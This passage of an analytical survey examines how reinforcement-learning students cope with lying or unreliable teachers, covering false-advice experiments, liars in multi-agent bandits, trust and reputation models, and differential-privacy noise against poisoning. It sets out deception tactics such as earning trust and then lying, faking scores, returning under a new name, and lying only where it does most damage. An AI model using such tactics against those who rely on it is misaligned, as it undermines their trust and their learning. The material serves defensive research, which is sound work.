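|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the best action | −29,007 | −54.0 | 341,791 | 3,747 |
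| Recommends a random action | −41,671 | −54.6 | 313,151 | 3,650 |
| Recommends the worst action | −43,965 | −54.3 | 307,926 | 3,775 |
| None | −42,355 | −54.1 | 318,073 | 3,767 |

The students reached about the same final level whoever taught them. While learning, though, the worst teacher's student took about 1,600 extra steps in the chain, or 1.6 per lie. This makes sense because a step in the wrong direction usually takes another step to undo. The honest teacher's benefit was much larger than this harm, as a thousand pieces of good advice saved over 13,000 steps.

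The Pac-Man result somewhat understates the harm a malicious teacher could do. The bad teacher in that experiment gave advice only when the student was already about to make a mistake, and replaced that mistake with a worse one. A malicious teacher would also override the student's good moves.

"Eventually" can also be a very long time, as the 7,200 visits above suggest. Zhan and Taylor extended their proofs from tables to estimates built as weighted sums of features, under extra conditions, but not to neural networks. Their theorems cover only a single learner in a fixed environment. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) gives guarantees about where learning settles when several agents learn at once with imperfect advisers, and reports experiments in which its algorithms were robust to poor advice.

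### Lies that keep coming

Finite advice budgets are common in this research, but a system in regular use might never stop asking for advice. Zhan and Taylor note that even unlimited advice does no lasting harm to the student's estimates, provided the student keeps trying every action in every state. A student that always obeys a teacher who never recommends the good action will never try that action, so it won't learn the action's value.

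False Q-values can do as much harm as false recommendations while arriving much less often. Suppose the student overwrites its table with the Q-values it receives, and on each visit to a state there is a 5% chance that a liar resets the worthless action's value to 20. The student picks the good action only if no lie has arrived in the last 14 visits, including the present one, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The liar therefore spoils about half of the student's choices, whereas false recommendations at the same rate would spoil 5%.

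The student can limit this by asking less as it gains experience. Under da Silva and colleagues' asking rule, which Zhu and colleagues also use, an agent with da Silva and colleagues' setting of 0.5 asks about 13 times per state in total, even if its budget is unlimited. If each lie wastes 14 tries, a liar that answers every request and always gives the false value of 20 for the worthless action could waste at most about 180 visits to each state on average.

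Advice that becomes a permanent part of the task is harder to overcome. In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020), an imperfect teacher penalised the student for every action it considered less than optimal. Students learned much faster at first, then levelled off below what plain Q-learning eventually achieved. More experience cannot correct this, because the penalties are part of the reward the student learns from. When the teacher penalised only the action it considered worst, the student's learning sped up less, but the student outperformed its teacher throughout.

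Standing rules can have a similar effect. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned markedly worse after it was told always to go up when on a ladder. The rule was not malicious and the environment contained no threats, but the rule was too general, and the agent had it from the start instead of getting advice where it needed it. A malicious teacher who could install such a rule would not need to give any further false advice.

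### How accurate teachers have to be

Mesto and Cruz tested how often teachers can be wrong before they stop being useful. Their student moves around a ten-by-ten grid looking for a goal, which jumps to a new place every ten episodes, cycling through the four corners and the centre. Five teachers have each mastered one of these positions, and the student always consults the one whose position matches the current goal. (A separate experiment, in which students pick their own teachers, belongs with the question of how they choose.)

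Mesto and Cruz describe a teacher by its availability, the chance that it answers at a given step, and its accuracy, the chance that an answer is its best action rather than its worst. The student always follows the advice. Mesto and Cruz tested all 25 combinations of availability and accuracy at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and ran each 50 times for 1,000 episodes.

| Availability | Accuracy | Average reward per episode |
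|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −14.85 |
| No teachers | – | −15.83 |

They report sharp thresholds at 0.6 for both accuracy and availability, below which students did no better than students without teachers. Accuracy mattered more than availability. With perfect teachers, students recovered within two or three episodes each time the goal moved. When both values were 0.6, recovery took four or five episodes, and when both were 0.2, students did not recover meaningfully before the goal moved again.

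The reported success rates are hard to reconcile with these rewards. The best combination reportedly reached the goal in 85% of episodes. Reaching the goal gives at most 10 and running out of time gives −10, so the average reward could be no higher than 7, well below the reported 9.23. The rewards do at least fall in the expected order.

Mesto and Cruz suggest that when accuracy is below 0.6, wrong advice misdirects the student's Q-value updates too often for the estimates to settle. They offer this as a plausible explanation but don't derive it. A simpler explanation is that at full availability the student never consults its own table, because it follows the advice whenever a teacher answers. Good advice moves it one cell closer to the goal, and the worst advice moves it one cell further away unless a wall stops it. At an accuracy of 0.6 it gains 0.2 cells per move on average, so a nine-cell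 trip takes about 45 moves instead of 9. At 0.5 it makes no progress on average, and at 0.4 it drifts away from the goal.

On this account the break-even point at full availability is about 0.5, and 0.6 is just the first level above it that they tested. The break-even point also depends on every wrong answer being the worst one. In a related test, Mesto and Cruz made the teachers less accurate about where the goal was. Errors of around one cell raised the average reward from −0.85 to 2.11, and only larger errors lowered it. They think the mild errors made students explore more.

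The experiment shows when advice starts to help more clearly than how much false advice hurts. Students without teachers reached the goal in only 18% of episodes, so bad teachers could not lower that rate much further. The goal also moved so often that students had almost no time to correct errors through their own experience, which is how Zhan and Taylor's students recovered.

The 0.6 figure may therefore not carry over to other tasks. In a grid without hazards, a wrong move adds two steps. A walking robot that takes one wrong step may fall, so it could need much more accurate teachers, whereas a student free to refuse advice could learn from less accurate ones. Mesto and Cruz say that their grid is deterministic and fully visible, and they list continuous control as the next thing to try. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* covers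 such tasks, including balancing a pole and controlling a simulated four-legged robot, with advice on half of all steps. But its advisers are right at least 90% of the time, so its results can't confirm or refute a threshold near 0.6.

### One liar among many honest agents

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) proves how much damage a liar can do in bandit problems. In its setup, n honest agents each face their own copy of the same bandit problem with K arms. Every agent pulls one arm per round and sees only its own rewards. An agent working alone has to explore all K arms, and its regret after T rounds grows in proportion to K · ln T / Δ, where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and any other arm, assumed here to be the same for every worse arm.

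Honest agents can do better by dividing the work. In a 2020 algorithm by Chawla and colleagues, each agent keeps roughly K/n of the arms permanently and two more temporarily. Now and then it asks a randomly chosen agent which arm that agent has lately played most. If it doesn't already have that arm, it swaps it in for the weaker of its two temporary ones. As long as at least one agent started with the best arm, that arm spreads to everyone. Regret falls to the order of (K/n) · ln T / Δ because each agent handles fewer arms at a time. With 100 arms and 25 agents, for example, each handles about six.

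Vial and colleagues add one malicious agent to this group, while the honest agents go on trusting every recommendation. The malicious agent doesn't even have to be clever, since it just names arms at random. They prove that in the long run each honest agent's regret is at least

α · (1 − 1/√α)² · (1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ + … + 1/Δ_K) · ln T

Here Δ₂ to Δ_K are the gaps for the worse arms, and α, which must exceed 1, sets the size of the exploration bonus. When α is 4, the value used in the simulations, the factor in front of the sum is 1. If there are 100 arms and every gap is 0.1, regret grows at least as fast as 990 · ln T. The sum runs over all 99 worse arms, as it would for an agent learning alone, so collaboration no longer helps.

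The proof shows that the liar keeps recommending every bad arm. In each conversation, an honest agent has a 1 in n chance of reaching the liar, who then names any particular arm with a chance of 1 in K. These chances are small, but the conversations never end, so each bad arm is recommended again and again. Once an agent is considering a bad arm, the arm's exploration bonus grows until the agent tries it, and ruling it out takes on the order of ln T / Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so every bad arm eventually adds about ln T / Δ.

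Adding honest agents doesn't change the result, because it makes each conversation less likely to involve the liar but can't bring that chance to zero. The bandit setting therefore differs from Zhan and Taylor's, in which the teacher's budget runs out and the student has the remaining time to recover.

This harm can take a long time to build up, though. Suppose the agents talk after rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, as in Vial and colleagues' simulations. Over 100,000 rounds an agent has 316 conversations. With 25 honest agents and one liar, about 13 of those are with the liar, who can introduce at most 13 of the 99 bad arms in that time. Hearing about one particular arm from the liar takes 2,500 conversations on average, or more than six million rounds. A group that runs for less time could therefore keep much of the benefit of working together.

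The damage comes sooner when there are more liars. Vial and colleagues simulated 25 honest agents, 10 liars and 100 arms. The trusting agents' regret was closer to that of agents who never communicated than to that of agents who knew from the start whom to ignore. In one version the liars could see everything and always recommended the bad arm that the honest agent had tried least. An honest agent plays such an arm a lot at first because it knows little about it, and may play it more than the best arm. The rule for replacing arms then treats the best arm as the weaker one. After about 60,000 rounds honest agents began throwing out the best arm, and their regret rose sharply. The same happened at around 40,000 rounds in a simulation with 15 liars and arms built from real film ratings.

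The lower bound applies to students that believe everything they hear, and more sceptical students can tolerate far more liars. Vial and colleagues' own remedy is to block teachers whose recommended arms perform badly. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies a setting in which almost half of each honest agent's neighbours may be Byzantine and send different information to different agents.

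## How a student chooses its teacher

A student with several teachers can avoid a liar by following another teacher, but first it has to find out whose advice works. *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem in which each teacher is an arm and the student's own judgement is another. The student pulls an arm by following that advice or judgement, and the outcome is the reward.

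As with slot machines, the student has to try a teacher to learn about it. Derstroff and colleagues point out that most earlier work on advice overlooked this need to explore. Their students choose at random, but favour the teachers they trust more:

P(j) = exp(vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ / τ)

Here vⱼ is the student's trust in teacher j, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. With trust values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the student follows the three teachers about 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it follows the first over 99% of the time. The temperature can fall as training goes on. The randomness here is for gathering evidence, but noise in the choice can also itself be a defence.

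Teachers are harder to judge than slot machines with fixed odds because the quality of their advice can change. A teacher that is still learning gets better, so the student should give recent results more weight than old ones. A lying teacher can also give good advice for as long as it predicts that the student is testing it.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence | Who produces it | Can a liar fake it? |
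|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own rewards | The teacher, or the environment if the student can watch | Freely if it reports them; only by really doing worse if the student watches |
| The teacher's experience of the state | The teacher | Freely |
| The student's rewards after following the advice | The environment | No, but the liar chooses when to give good advice |
| The student's own estimate of the advised action | The student | Not directly, though earlier false advice may have distorted it |
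| Other agents' reports about the teacher | Those agents | Yes, if they lie or the teacher has accomplices |

A teacher can lie about its own score, so a student does better to observe the teacher's performance directly. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that sees an expert's payoffs but not which arm the expert pulled. The expert can't invent payoffs in this setting, but it can still mislead the learner by pulling a bad arm on purpose.

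Suppose arm 1 pays 90% of the time and arm 2 pays 30%. The learner doesn't know this, and thinks it equally likely that arm 2 is the better arm and pays 50%. It also assumes that the expert always pulls the better arm, so it expects a payoff rate of either 90% or 50%. If the expert pulls arm 2 on more than 28% of rounds, the rate drops below about 73% and fits the wrong possibility better. The longer the learner watches, the surer it becomes that arm 2 is better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this outcome "confidently wrong". The expert loses an average of 0.6 coins each time it pulls arm 2, so a self-interested expert would need a good reason to do it. Their remedy is for the learner to estimate how often the expert pulls each arm, along with what the arms pay, but this works only if the expert keeps pulling each arm at the same rate.

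A teacher's experience of a state is weaker evidence because only the teacher measures it. The familiarity test in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps honest but inexperienced teachers from giving advice they can't support, but a dishonest teacher can skip the test.

The student's own rewards are harder to fake because they come from the environment. But the reward for a single move may not distinguish good advice from bad. In the three-by-three grid, moving right from A and moving down from A both cost 0.1. Derstroff and colleagues therefore add the student's estimate of what the next state is worth:

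v ← (1 − α) · v + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action the student would choose for itself in the next state. With a fully trained table, the term in square brackets is 8.90 for "right" and 7.02 for "down", so the bad advice shows up. With a table of zeros, both come to −0.1. The student can therefore recognise bad advice of this kind only after it has learned something about the task.

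Before it moves, the student can also use its table to compare the values of the actions its teachers recommend. This protects it from obviously bad advice, whoever gave it. But a beginner may reject an expert's advice because its own estimates are poor, and the method doesn't record which teachers gave bad advice.

Derstroff and colleagues combined these two kinds of evidence with a shared leaderboard, where students pool their results with each teacher. Students gather evidence faster this way than any one of them could alone, as long as they enter true results. In one test, the students had to cross a large room and got no reward until they reached a goal, while one adversary always advised moving away from it. The students learned to ignore the adversary and still did better than a student learning alone.

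When all the peers were honest, careful choice mattered much less. On four simulated movement tasks, the average score, scaled to 100, was 59.7 for students learning alone, 65.0 for those that picked among their peers' suggestions at random, and 67.1 for those that used all three kinds of evidence. In the largest room, random picking scored 69 and careful choice 58. Most of the benefit in these tests seems to come from having peers at all, and choosing carefully among them helps mainly when one is hostile.

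A single trust value per teacher also hides differences between states. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), the student learns a value for each teacher in each state. In one experiment in Pommerman, a game in which players fight with bombs, each of four teachers knew one skill, such as escaping from an enemy, and gave more or less random advice about everything else. The four would have had similar overall scores, but the student learned which teacher to follow in each situation and did better than the teachers' average. The bad advice in the paper's experiments came from ignorance rather than malice.

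### Counting good and bad outcomes

A simple way to keep a teacher's record is to count how often its advice worked. After g good and b bad outcomes, the teacher's expected reliability is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the student has any evidence. A teacher with 8 good and 2 bad outcomes scores 9/12, or 0.75. The raw share of good outcomes is 0.8, but ten outcomes are too few to rule out luck.

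*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) uses this score for trade between software agents, where a good outcome is a contract that the other side fulfils. It adds a confidence measure, the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the score. The numbers below are for a margin of 0.1.

| Good | Bad | Expected reliability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 20% |
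| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 58% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 99% |

The score treats every outcome as either good or bad, so a wrong turn that reduces the reward by 0.1 counts as much as a fall that ends the episode. The student also has to decide which outcomes count as good. A sensible test is whether the advised action did better than the student expected from its own choice, and Derstroff and colleagues use a version of this test.

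### Reporters who lie about others

In TRAVOS, an agent that has too little confidence in its own assessment of a partner asks other agents about their dealings with that partner. If they all told the truth, it could add their counts of good and bad outcomes to its own. But a reporter may be a friend or a rival of the partner it describes, and it can make its opinion count for more by claiming a lot of experience. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an agent has a score of 0.66 based on about 800 outcomes. A report of roughly 200 good and 200 bad outcomes lowers this to 0.61, and a report of 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51.

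TRAVOS therefore keeps a record of the reporters too. It sorts their opinions into five bands, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and checks what happened when the agent later dealt with the partners they described. Suppose a reporter describes a partner with 9 good outcomes and 1 bad, which gives a score of 0.83, in the top band. The agent looks up its own dealings with everyone this reporter has placed in that band. The probability that such partners really belong there is 68% if 9 out of 10 dealings went well, and practically zero if only 2 out of 10 did. For a reporter with no record, the probability is 20%, the width of the band.

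This probability, ρ, sets how far TRAVOS shrinks the report towards knowing nothing:

E′ = 0.5 + ρ · (E − 0.5)

σ′ = 0.289 + ρ · (σ − 0.289)

E is the score that the report implies and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain that score is. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the values for no evidence at all. TRAVOS then converts the result back into counts:

| Report | Reporter's record in that band | What the report counts as |
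|---|---|---|
| 9 good, 1 bad | 9 of 10 went well | 3.7 good, 0.8 bad |
| 9 good, 1 bad | None | 0.6 good, 0.2 bad |
| 4,999 good, 1 bad | None | 1.1 good, 0.4 bad |

An unknown reporter thus gains almost nothing by exaggerating its experience.

Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 reporters and 101 sellers, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1. Lying reporters inverted their opinions, so they reported a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. When half the reporters lied, TRAVOS still estimated the sellers' reliability better than a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every seller. When all of them lied, TRAVOS did worse than guessing, though it improved as it gained experience with the reporters. The rival system, which discards opinions far from the average, made larger errors in most conditions and did not improve, because it keeps no record of the reporters.

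This protection depends on the buyer's own experience, because TRAVOS rates reporters by what happened to the buyer afterwards. When half the reporters lied and the buyer had only ten past dealings with each, listening to them made its estimates temporarily worse than using its own experience alone. With 20 dealings each, this no longer happened.

A more selective liar could do better than the ones in this test. TRAVOS pools a reporter's opinions about all partners in the same band, so a reporter could describe 50 good teachers truthfully and then recommend one malicious accomplice. Its record would stay nearly perfect until the student had followed the accomplice several times, and even then the bad outcomes would be a small part of it.

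### Good performers and good teachers

Even an honest record of a teacher's own rewards may not identify the best teacher. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained six Pac-Man players for 1,000 games each. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. The sixth used R-learning, which compares rewards with their long-run average instead of discounting them. Each player then taught five kinds of beginner, suggesting a move on every fourth step until it had made 1,000 suggestions.

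The R-learning player had the lowest score when it played alone, but it was almost as good a teacher as the best of the other five, and all its students improved. Some players with higher scores were less effective teachers. One of them, with a discount factor of 0.2, made a student with the same discount factor perform significantly worse than it did without advice.

A likely reason is that a teacher's Q-values assume that the player will keep acting as the teacher would. A student that gets advice on one step in four makes the next three moves itself. A route past the ghosts that is excellent for an expert may kill a beginner who can't finish it, so the best advice for a beginner is a move that turns out well whatever the beginner does next.

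In these tests, teachers whose own scores varied less relative to their average tended to teach better. Fachantidis and colleagues checked this with 30 more Q-learning teachers that differed only in their experience. The correlation between a teacher's relative variation and its student's score was about −0.3. The correlation between the teacher's average score and the student's was about 0.3, just short of statistical significance. Both correlations are weak, so a student that chose its teacher by either measure would often choose wrongly. The student's results after following the advice are better evidence because they measure teaching directly.

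### The students that chose the lowest rewards

Using rewards as evidence can also go wrong because of how the student adds them up. In Mesto and Cruz's second experiment, the goal stays in one corner of the ten-by-ten grid, and all five teachers have learned to reach it. Each trained with a different set of rewards:

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| T0, "high reward" | 100 | −0.1 |
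| T1, "low penalty" | 10 | −0.01 |
| T2, "balanced" | 10 | −0.1 |
| T3, "high penalty" | 10 | −1 |
| T4, "conservative" | 5 | −0.05 |

The student always consults the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose T4 93.16% of the time, T0 1.49%, and the other three a combined 5.35%. Mesto and Cruz call this a conservative bias and compare it to investors who accept lower returns for less risk. They explain that students often fail early on, so a teacher with a small step penalty gets ahead in total reward, and the student then keeps choosing it.

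The table of teachers doesn't fit this explanation, because T1's step penalty is five times smaller than T4's. Over 50 steps without reaching the goal, T1 loses 0.5 and T4 loses 2.5. If the student crosses the grid to the goal in 18 moves, T1 gains 9.83 and T4 gains 4.15. T1 does better in both cases, so students should have preferred it if the explanation were right. Mesto and Cruz's reward formula also includes a penalty for running out of time, which can differ between teachers. They don't list this penalty in the teachers' profiles, and a much smaller one for T4 might explain the result.

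The second half of the explanation is more convincing. A teacher's total reward depends on how often the student has used it as well as on how good it is. Suppose one teacher has brought the student a reward of 1 on each of ten trips, while another would bring 9 per trip but has never been used. The totals are 10 and 0, so the student stays with the first teacher, whose lead grows with every trip. When rewards are negative, totals instead favour teachers the student has used less. A teacher that brought a reward of −1 on each of ten trips ranks below one that brought −3 on its only trip.

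This lock-in can explain why a student sticks to one teacher, but not why that teacher was T4 in 24 of the 25 combinations of availability and accuracy. The teachers also differed in where they started training and in how much they explored. If Mesto and Cruz list the exploration rates in the same order as the teachers, T4 explored the most, with 30% random moves, so it may have learned more of the grid and given better advice. Repeating the experiment with these settings shuffled among the teachers would test whether they explain the preference for T4.

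The task also offers little for a cautious student to prefer, because the grid has no hazards and the shortest path to the goal is the best policy under all five sets of rewards. The selection rule doesn't measure risk either. The result is better evidence about the rule than about what learning agents prefer.

If the student credits each teacher on that teacher's own reward scale, as the explanation about step penalties requires, a lying teacher could also easily exploit the rule by announcing a scale with high rewards. The student would avoid both this problem and the lock-in if it averaged its own rewards for each teacher and gave little-used teachers an exploration bonus, as UCB1 does.

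### The limits of a track record

A teacher can earn trust to abuse it later. Suppose a student follows any teacher whose expected reliability is at least 0.75. After 90 pieces of good advice and no bad advice, a teacher scores 0.99. It can then lie 30 times in a row before the student drops it. In the "pre-learning" phase of *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, the student evaluates a teacher before relying on it. A trial period like this has the same weakness, since a liar can wait until it is over. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes agents don't change their behaviour over time, and that this assumption is often unsafe.

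Forgetting old evidence helps. If the student multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome, even a perfect teacher never has more than about ten good outcomes, and three lies in a row take it below 0.75. But this also penalizes honest teachers. One that is right 90% of the time usually scores about 0.83, and two mistakes in a row take it below 0.75. Derstroff and colleagues discount old evidence much more heavily. They set α in their trust formula to 0.99, which, as they write it, gives the latest advice 99% of the weight. A liar's earlier good advice then gives it almost no protection, but it also needs only one good answer to win back the student's trust.

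Adjusting the rate of forgetting cannot stop a teacher that is right nine times out of ten and gives false advice only in the states where it does most damage, because its score matches the honest teacher's. Some defences block a teacher after its advice fails, but they also need a threshold for how much failure triggers the block.

The student needs advice most at the start of learning, when it has the least evidence about its teachers. Suppose one teacher is right 75% of the time and another 60%. After the student has tried each teacher ten times, the worse one has the better record about one time in six, and the two tie about one time in seven.

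Subramanian and colleagues deal with this shortage by having the student rely on agreement among teachers at first. For each action, the student takes the highest value among the teachers that recommend it, then adds the values of the others that recommend it, divided by the number of visits to that state. Suppose two teachers with values of 3 recommend "left" and one with a value of 5 recommends "right". On the first visit "left" wins by 6 to 5, and on the second "right" wins by 5 to 4.5. The majority's influence fades quickly, but on early visits a group of liars can outvote a better teacher.

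A student can also learn more from each answer by choosing whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes how to pick the most informative teacher when teachers compare two items and the student has to work out the items' values. Each teacher has a rationality parameter, β. If one item is worth 1 more than the other, a teacher with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a teacher with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a price for each teacher's answers and a way to estimate β. Both models treat wrong answers as random mistakes, so a teacher that lied only about the pairs that mattered to it would look like a slightly careless one.

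More evidence helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models but can have only a few of the answers scored. They prove an upper bound on its regret that doubles when the number of scored answers falls to a quarter. Feedback is similarly limited for language models that learn which other models to trust. The models in this proof are not deceptive.

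A liar can also leave the student with little evidence by coming back under a new name. A newcomer scores 0.5 under the uniform prior, so any teacher scoring below that gains by starting again. A lower starting score would remove the incentive but also make students less likely to try an honest newcomer.

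## Adding noise to the choice of teacher

If a student always follows the teacher with the highest score, a liar that can fake the highest score controls every choice the student makes. The student could try to detect fake scores, or it could choose partly at random, so that a high score makes a teacher more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it.

*Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes this kind of randomness as a defence. Students add noise to the rewards they use to select teachers, which is meant to reduce the influence of malicious agents without identifying them. The amount of noise is based on differential privacy, a technique for publishing facts about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them.

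### How differential privacy works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people cheat on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time, so a "yes" is only weak evidence that the person cheats. The researcher can still estimate the total, because the random answers follow known odds. If 40% of a large group say "yes", about 30% are cheats.

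Changing one person's true answer changes the chance of any given reply by a factor of three at most. Differential privacy turns this kind of limit into a general definition. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget (unrelated to the exploration rate in ε-greedy). In the tax survey e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. With ε at 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. With ε at 0, the output does not depend on the data.

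Privacy researchers value this limit because outsiders can learn little about a record from the output. It also means that whoever supplies the record can do little to change the output, which is what a student needs against a teacher who lies.

How much noise the procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the furthest that one record can move the result:

Δf = max |f(D) − f(D′)|

A count of people has a sensitivity of 1. An average of 20 scores between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 0.05, because changing one score from 0 to 1 moves the average by 0.05.

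The Laplace mechanism adds noise to a number f(D) and publishes f(D) + Lap(Δf/ε), where Lap(b) is a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and has an average size of b. When the sensitivity Δf is 1, the noise has an average size of 1 if ε is 1, and 10 if ε is 0.1. To choose a teacher this way, the student adds separate noise to each teacher's score and follows the teacher with the highest noisy score. *Lecture 4*, a set of university slides, calls this procedure "report noisy max" and uses it to pick the winner of a vote.

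The exponential mechanism makes the choice directly. It picks teacher j with probability

P(j) = exp(ε·qⱼ / 2Δ) / Σₖ exp(ε·qₖ / 2Δ)

where qⱼ is the teacher's score and Δ is the sensitivity of the scores. This is the formula that Derstroff and colleagues' students use to explore, with the temperature τ set to 2Δ/ε. A student that explores in this way already has some of the protection, then, though perhaps very little. If the sensitivity is 1, a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to an ε of 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million.

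### How the students choose

According to the abstract of Ye and colleagues' paper, the students use the Laplace mechanism. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020), a survey by the same group, describes the method as using an exponential mechanism in the text but lists it under the Laplace mechanism in a summary table. The choice of mechanism matters less than where the scores come from.

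The survey's example is a group of robots that sweep rubbish from a grid. One robot asks its neighbours for advice and two reply. One recommends the best action it knows for the robot's position. The other is malicious and always gives false advice. The robot uses a differentially private rule to choose between them, with probabilities that, according to the survey, depend on "the reward history provided by neighbors". The robot never has to decide which neighbour is lying, but the survey also counts this as a limitation, since the method never identifies the malicious agents.

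According to the survey, the exponential mechanism may filter out the malicious neighbour's advice with high probability, because that advice is always false. This can happen only if the false advice has given the neighbour a low score. The filtering then comes from the score, and the noise weakens it, since a student without noise would never follow the neighbour with the lower score. If neighbours do supply their own reward histories, a malicious one can claim a good history, and the mechanism will then be more likely to select that neighbour.

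According to the survey, when malicious agents were present, the method earned more total reward, learned faster and needed less communication than one in which agents broadcast their requests to all their neighbours. This is evidence for the method as a whole. Isolating the effect of the noise would require comparing the method with a student that picks the neighbour with the highest score and with one that picks a neighbour at random.

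### When noise helps and when it hurts

A small calculation shows what to expect from such a comparison. Let scores run from 0 to 1, with a sensitivity of 1, and let the student use the exponential mechanism with ε at 1. An honest teacher has a score of 0.8, and a liar has faked a score of 1.0. Without noise the student would always follow the liar. With noise it follows the liar with probability

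e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.4) = 0.52

so the noise prevents almost half of the mistakes. Now suppose that the liar can't fake its score, which is a truthful 0.2. Without noise the student would always follow the honest teacher. With noise it does so only 57% of the time.

The table shows how often the student follows the liar at other settings. The last column gives e^ε, the factor by which one changed record may multiply the probability of an outcome.

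| ε | Liar's score faked (1.0 against 0.8) | Liar's score truthful (0.2 against 0.8) | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 49% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 52% | 43% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 62% | 18% | 148 |
| 10 | 73% | 5% | 22,026 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2% | 485 million |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | no limit |

The guarantee is meaningful only when there is so much noise that the student chooses a teacher almost at random. Reducing the noise enough for the student to make good use of truthful scores makes the guarantee almost meaningless.

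Laplace noise gives similar results. At ε = 1, the student follows the faker 55% of the time, and when the rival is truthful, it follows the honest teacher 64% of the time. Laplace noise does somewhat better than the exponential formula with truthful scores because this calculation assumes that a record affects only one teacher's score. The exponential formula includes a factor of 2 to cover records that raise one score and lower another. Without that factor, its figures would be 55% and 65%.

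Whether the noise helps depends on how often liars fake their scores. Suppose the student loses 5 each time it follows the liar and nothing when it follows the honest teacher. Without noise, it loses 5 when the liar has faked its score and nothing otherwise. With ε at 1, the average losses are 2.62 and 2.13, so the noise reduces the student's overall average loss only if the liar has faked its score in more than 47% of choices. With ε at 20, that threshold falls to about 2%, but the noise removes only 12% of the loss from faked scores. A student could pick a sensible ε if it knew how common fakes were, but it would need some way to find out.

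Noise works much better when liars are rare. If nine honest teachers have scores of 0.8 and one liar has faked a 1.0, a student with ε at 1 follows the liar 11% of the time instead of always. But if one honest teacher has a score of 0.8 and nine liars have truthful scores of 0.2, the student follows the honest teacher 13% of the time instead of always. Picking at random would give 10% in both cases, so nearly all of this effect comes from ignoring the scores. That does little harm when most teachers are honest and about equally good. In Derstroff and colleagues' movement tasks, for example, students that picked at random among honest peers scored almost as well as students that chose carefully.

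Noise also reduces what a self-interested teacher gains by lying about itself. Without noise, a teacher that inflates its score from 0.2 to 1.0 goes from never being chosen to always being chosen. With ε at 1, its share of the student's requests rises only from 43% to 52%, so lying may no longer be worthwhile if faking a record takes any effort. The survey describes a system for scheduling electric vehicle charging in which users similarly have little reason to misstate their needs, because no single user's stated needs can change the schedule much. However, noise also gives a bad teacher little reason to improve, since one whose advice deserves a score of 0.2 still gets 43% of the requests.

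### The argument for a guarantee

These examples use particular scores. The attraction of differential privacy is that it gives a limit for any scores and any lie, provided three premises hold:

- The liar can influence the student's choice of teacher through only one record.
- The choice is ε-differentially private with respect to that record.
- The student's loss is never negative, and the record affects it only by affecting the choice.

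It follows that faking the record can multiply the student's expected loss by at most e^ε.

The proof is short. Take any amount a, and consider all the choices that would cost the student more than a. These choices form a set of outputs, so by the definition of differential privacy, faking the record can multiply the probability of a loss above a by at most e^ε. The expected value of a loss that is never negative is the sum of these probabilities over every possible a:

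E[loss] = ∫₀^∞ P(loss > a) da

If faking the record multiplies each of them by at most e^ε, it can't multiply the total by more than that either.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved this result in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* for a different problem, in which an attacker alters some of a machine learning model's training data. Their attacker knows all the data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, and lacks only the random numbers the algorithm will draw. The student's defence therefore doesn't depend on keeping the method secret. It also doesn't need most teachers to be honest, because the theorem compares the same group of teachers with and without the fake record.

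The theorem also covers an attacker that changes k records. Each change can multiply the loss by at most e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by at most e^(kε). To multiply the loss by τ, the attacker has to change at least (ln τ)/ε records. With ε at 0.1, doubling the loss takes at least 7 records and a tenfold increase takes at least 24. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks worked once the attacker could change enough of the data, although they did less damage than the theorem allows.

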